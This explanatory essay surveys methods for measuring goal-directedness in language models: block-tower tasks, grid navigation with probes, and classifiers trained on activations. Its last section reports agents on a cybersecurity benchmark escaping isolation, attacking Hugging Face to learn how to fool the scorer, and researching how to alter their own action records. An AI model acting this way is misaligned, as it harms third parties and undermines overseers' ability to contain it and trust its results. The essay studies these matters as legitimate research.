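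In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres high, the possible towers are 14, 16 and 18 centimetres, and random choices average 16. If the model can measure blocks well enough to average 17.6 but its towers average only 16.8, it achieves half the improvement over random choice that its ability allows, so its score is $0.8/1.6 = 0.5$. If it could measure only well enough to average 16.8, the same towers would score 1. Because the score accounts for ability, it is useful for goals that a system never fully reaches.

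Everitt and colleagues estimated $R^*$ by testing each ability separately. To test measuring, they asked the model for the height of one block, with no limit on the number of readings it could take. Each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height, so a single reading of a 10-centimetre block is typically off by about 1 centimetre, and the average of 25 readings by about 0.2 centimetres. They then ran 10,000 simulations. In each one, they added errors from this test to the blocks' true heights, picked the two blocks that now seemed tallest, and recorded the true height of a tower built from those two.

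In the other three tasks, the goal was to make two towers as close in height as possible. In one, the model was given the block heights and only had to name an arrangement. In another, it also had to build the towers, while 20 per cent of its actions were replaced with random ones and Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The last task added the noisy measurements.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with scores so near 1 that the researchers couldn't be certain either model fell short. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

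Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The longer text in the larger tasks didn't explain the drop. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, then built towers without doing so, and they weren't the best possible. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement.

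Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it", and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. But even with encouragement, it fell far short of what its measuring ability allowed.

Ranking the models by persistence gave a similar order, with some exceptions. In one test, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. In another, the researchers counted how many readings a model took before stating a block's height. Some weaker models took a great many readings because they got stuck repeating the same output, so a high count did not necessarily show persistence.

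The capability estimates are accurate only if the model uses its full ability in the short tests. If it underperforms there too, $R^*$ will be too low and the score too high. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones, which seems reasonable but is hard to check from outside.

More importantly, they tested only the goal in the prompt. They note that developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, and either tendency would discourage it from measuring a block 25 times. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean that the model pursues tall towers weakly, or that it pursues both tall towers and brevity. An experimenter could distinguish these by making extra readings require no extra text, for example by letting one command return 25 of them.

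### A useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids toward a goal square. They compared its behaviour with what they could read from inside the network. The model received the whole grid as text before each move, so it didn't have to explore or remember anything.

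The researchers generated 300 grids, ranging from 7 to 15 squares across and from open floors to mazes, and ran the model 10 times on each. It made the best available move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. It never made a wrong move on open floors, but a third of its moves in mazes were wrong. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the layout of the task rather than following a habit such as heading for the bottom right corner.

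The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Evidently, the key was mostly just a means of reaching the goal. But 75 per cent of the model's remaining wrong moves were toward the key, which is hard to explain if the model was steering only toward the goal square.

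In a third kind of grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them passed over a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal 71 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in matching grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction in the prompt didn't fully override this. If so, the prompt didn't fully describe what the model was steering toward.

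### Reading a map inside the network

A model that takes a wrong turn may not be trying to reach the goal, or it may be trying but have the wrong location for it. Arghal and colleagues used *probes* to look for the second possibility. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's *activations*, the numbers the network computes while processing a text. Their probe received activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produced a map.

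The maps were imprecise. The best probe classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, reaching 76 per cent on grids 11 squares across. It often labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal and missed many walls. But its best estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were on average less than 2 squares off, even on the largest grids.

The researchers then worked out the best move on each decoded map and compared it with what the model did.

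| Comparison | Average across grid sizes |
|---|---|
| Moves that were best on the real grid | 86.9% |
| Moves that were best on the decoded map | 82.5% |
| Mistakes on the real grid that were best on the decoded map | 57.9% |

Arghal and colleagues take the last figure as evidence that many of the failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This improves on judging behaviour alone, which would count all of these moves as evidence against the goal. But some of the matches must be luck. On a fairly open floor, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so even a map with the goal in the wrong place will sometimes fit a mistaken move.

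The first two figures also fit poorly with the idea that the model was following the decoded map, because the real grid predicted its moves better. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing each blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. But allowing ten positions also makes more moves count as correct, so the figure would rise somewhat even if the map contained nothing useful.

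They also trained a probe to predict the model's next ten moves at once. The probe got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning, and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for independent random guesses. Part of this gap may arise because an agent crossing a grid often repeats the same move. Reasoning made the next move easier to decode but the longer plan harder, and it reduced the accuracy of the map from 75 to 60 per cent. An analyst looking for the goal would therefore find different information before and after the reasoning.

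Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model uses the map that the probes read from its activations. They took activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and inserted them into the current run. Doing this in a single layer, at the tokens where the probes had read the map, had no effect on the model's moves. Its behaviour changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or at the one just before the move. Replacing everything the network has computed about the grid is not very different from showing it another grid. The probes therefore found information that correlated with the model's choices, but the researchers haven't yet shown that the map guides those choices.

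### Learning from examples of goal-directedness

The map probe's output can be checked because the experimenters know where the goal square is. Training a probe to recognise goal-directedness itself is harder, because someone has to supply examples of systems with and without it.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, generated the examples. In small artificial environments, one can pick a decision rule at random, or pick a reward at random and find a rule that earns nearly as much of it as possible. They expected the most far-sighted rules to come from *sparse* rewards, which are zero almost everywhere, because an agent has to plan several steps ahead to reach them. A classifier then learns to tell two of these groups apart. With equally many examples of each, a rule's goal-directedness is

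$$G = \frac{q}{1-q},$$

where $q$ is the classifier's probability that the rule came from the more goal-directed group. If $q = 0.8$, for example, $G = 4$. This score doesn't say which goal the rule serves.

In 10,000 environments with ten states each, the classifier's most useful clue was whether a rule ever kept the agent in the same state. The rules that the classifier rated as goal-directed tended to keep the agent moving and to reach more states. That fits an agent that hasn't reached its goal yet, but a cart that had already parked by its lamp would look less goal-directed by this standard.

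In their language-model experiments, Xu and Rivera used training signals in place of rewards. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B on school mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token in a solution, and others from one random token, to resemble a sparse reward. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart by their activations, and it still did so when the researchers retrained the copies on a different set of mathematics problems. It also placed copies that had learned from ten tokens between the two groups.

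The classifier had learned something general, but it may not have been goal-directedness. A copy that learns from one token per problem receives much less training signal than one that learns from every token, so the classifier may have detected how much training had changed each copy. That would also explain why the ten-token copies fell in the middle. Xu and Rivera call their evidence preliminary and acknowledge that ground truth is hard to establish when definitions of goal-directedness vary.

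Rajcic and Søgaard object to this approach in general because researchers choose common examples of goal-directed systems and hope the probe will generalise from them, but can't check whether it has without exact criteria. Training a probe on one-token copies assumes that those copies are the goal-directed ones. The map probe has the milder problem of being limited to its makers' categories. It can label a square as agent, goal, wall or floor, but would have no label for a key.

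Rajcic and Søgaard add that different systems may pursue the same goal through quite different internal processes. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights (its adjustable numbers) which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a reason not to expect a goal to have the same signature in every network. It is weaker evidence against Xu and Rivera, because they compared activations from copies of a single model, which are more likely to represent similar things in similar ways. It is also debatable whether a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal at all.

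### What were the agents looking for?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

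According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they judged instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

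What the agents obtained doesn't settle the question, because they were looking for records of other attempts at such tasks, which could contain both solutions and clues about the scoring. The end of the runs didn't help either, because many of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably before they could submit anything.

The order of events is more informative. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task. If they had wanted only the flags, they would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face days later. This reasoning resembles Ward and colleagues' test for intention, with the flag as the guaranteed outcome.

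It doesn't rule out that the agents wanted worked solutions showing how to get the flag in the intended way. But Wijk and colleagues point out that many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no such solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs have none.

The agents could have submitted the flags they had, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't included such a check. An observer who knew the real scoring rule but not the agents' belief might have concluded that they weren't trying to pass, since they had a passing answer and didn't submit it.

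Wijk and colleagues learned of this belief from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual runs, which included the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. Some gave other reasons, including finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared resources. So both motives were present, and the disagreement with OpenAI's account is about which was the main one.

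An agent's written reasoning is also part of its output, and the reason it states may not be what drives its behaviour. In this case, the stated reason fits other things the agents did. Many researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, which makes sense if they expected the scorer to read those records but would be pointless if they only wanted answers.

The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it. They warn that it made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and may have misled them without their noticing. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the others were instances of an internal OpenAI model that the investigators could not run, so they could not test how it behaved when its circumstances changed.

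Rajcic and Søgaard argue that reading reasoning logs is highly subjective, and would prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations. A simulation could help here if the experimenter used a scorer that really checked how the agents got the flag, and gave them a full description of it. Agents that had been looking for information about the scorer would then have no further reason to break in, while those looking for worked solutions would. Just telling the agents the truth about the original scorer wouldn't work, because they would submit their flags and stop, whichever kind of information they had been looking for.

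Both kinds of information were presumably means to a passing score, but it isn't clear whose score mattered. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, to give the others information about the scorer. They may have been pursuing the success of the group, or following requests from other agents, since one researcher mentioned that training had rewarded cooperation in some cases. But many of these agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and other agents used that belief to recruit them. The evidence of a shared goal would be stronger if agents that still expected to pass had been equally willing to fail.
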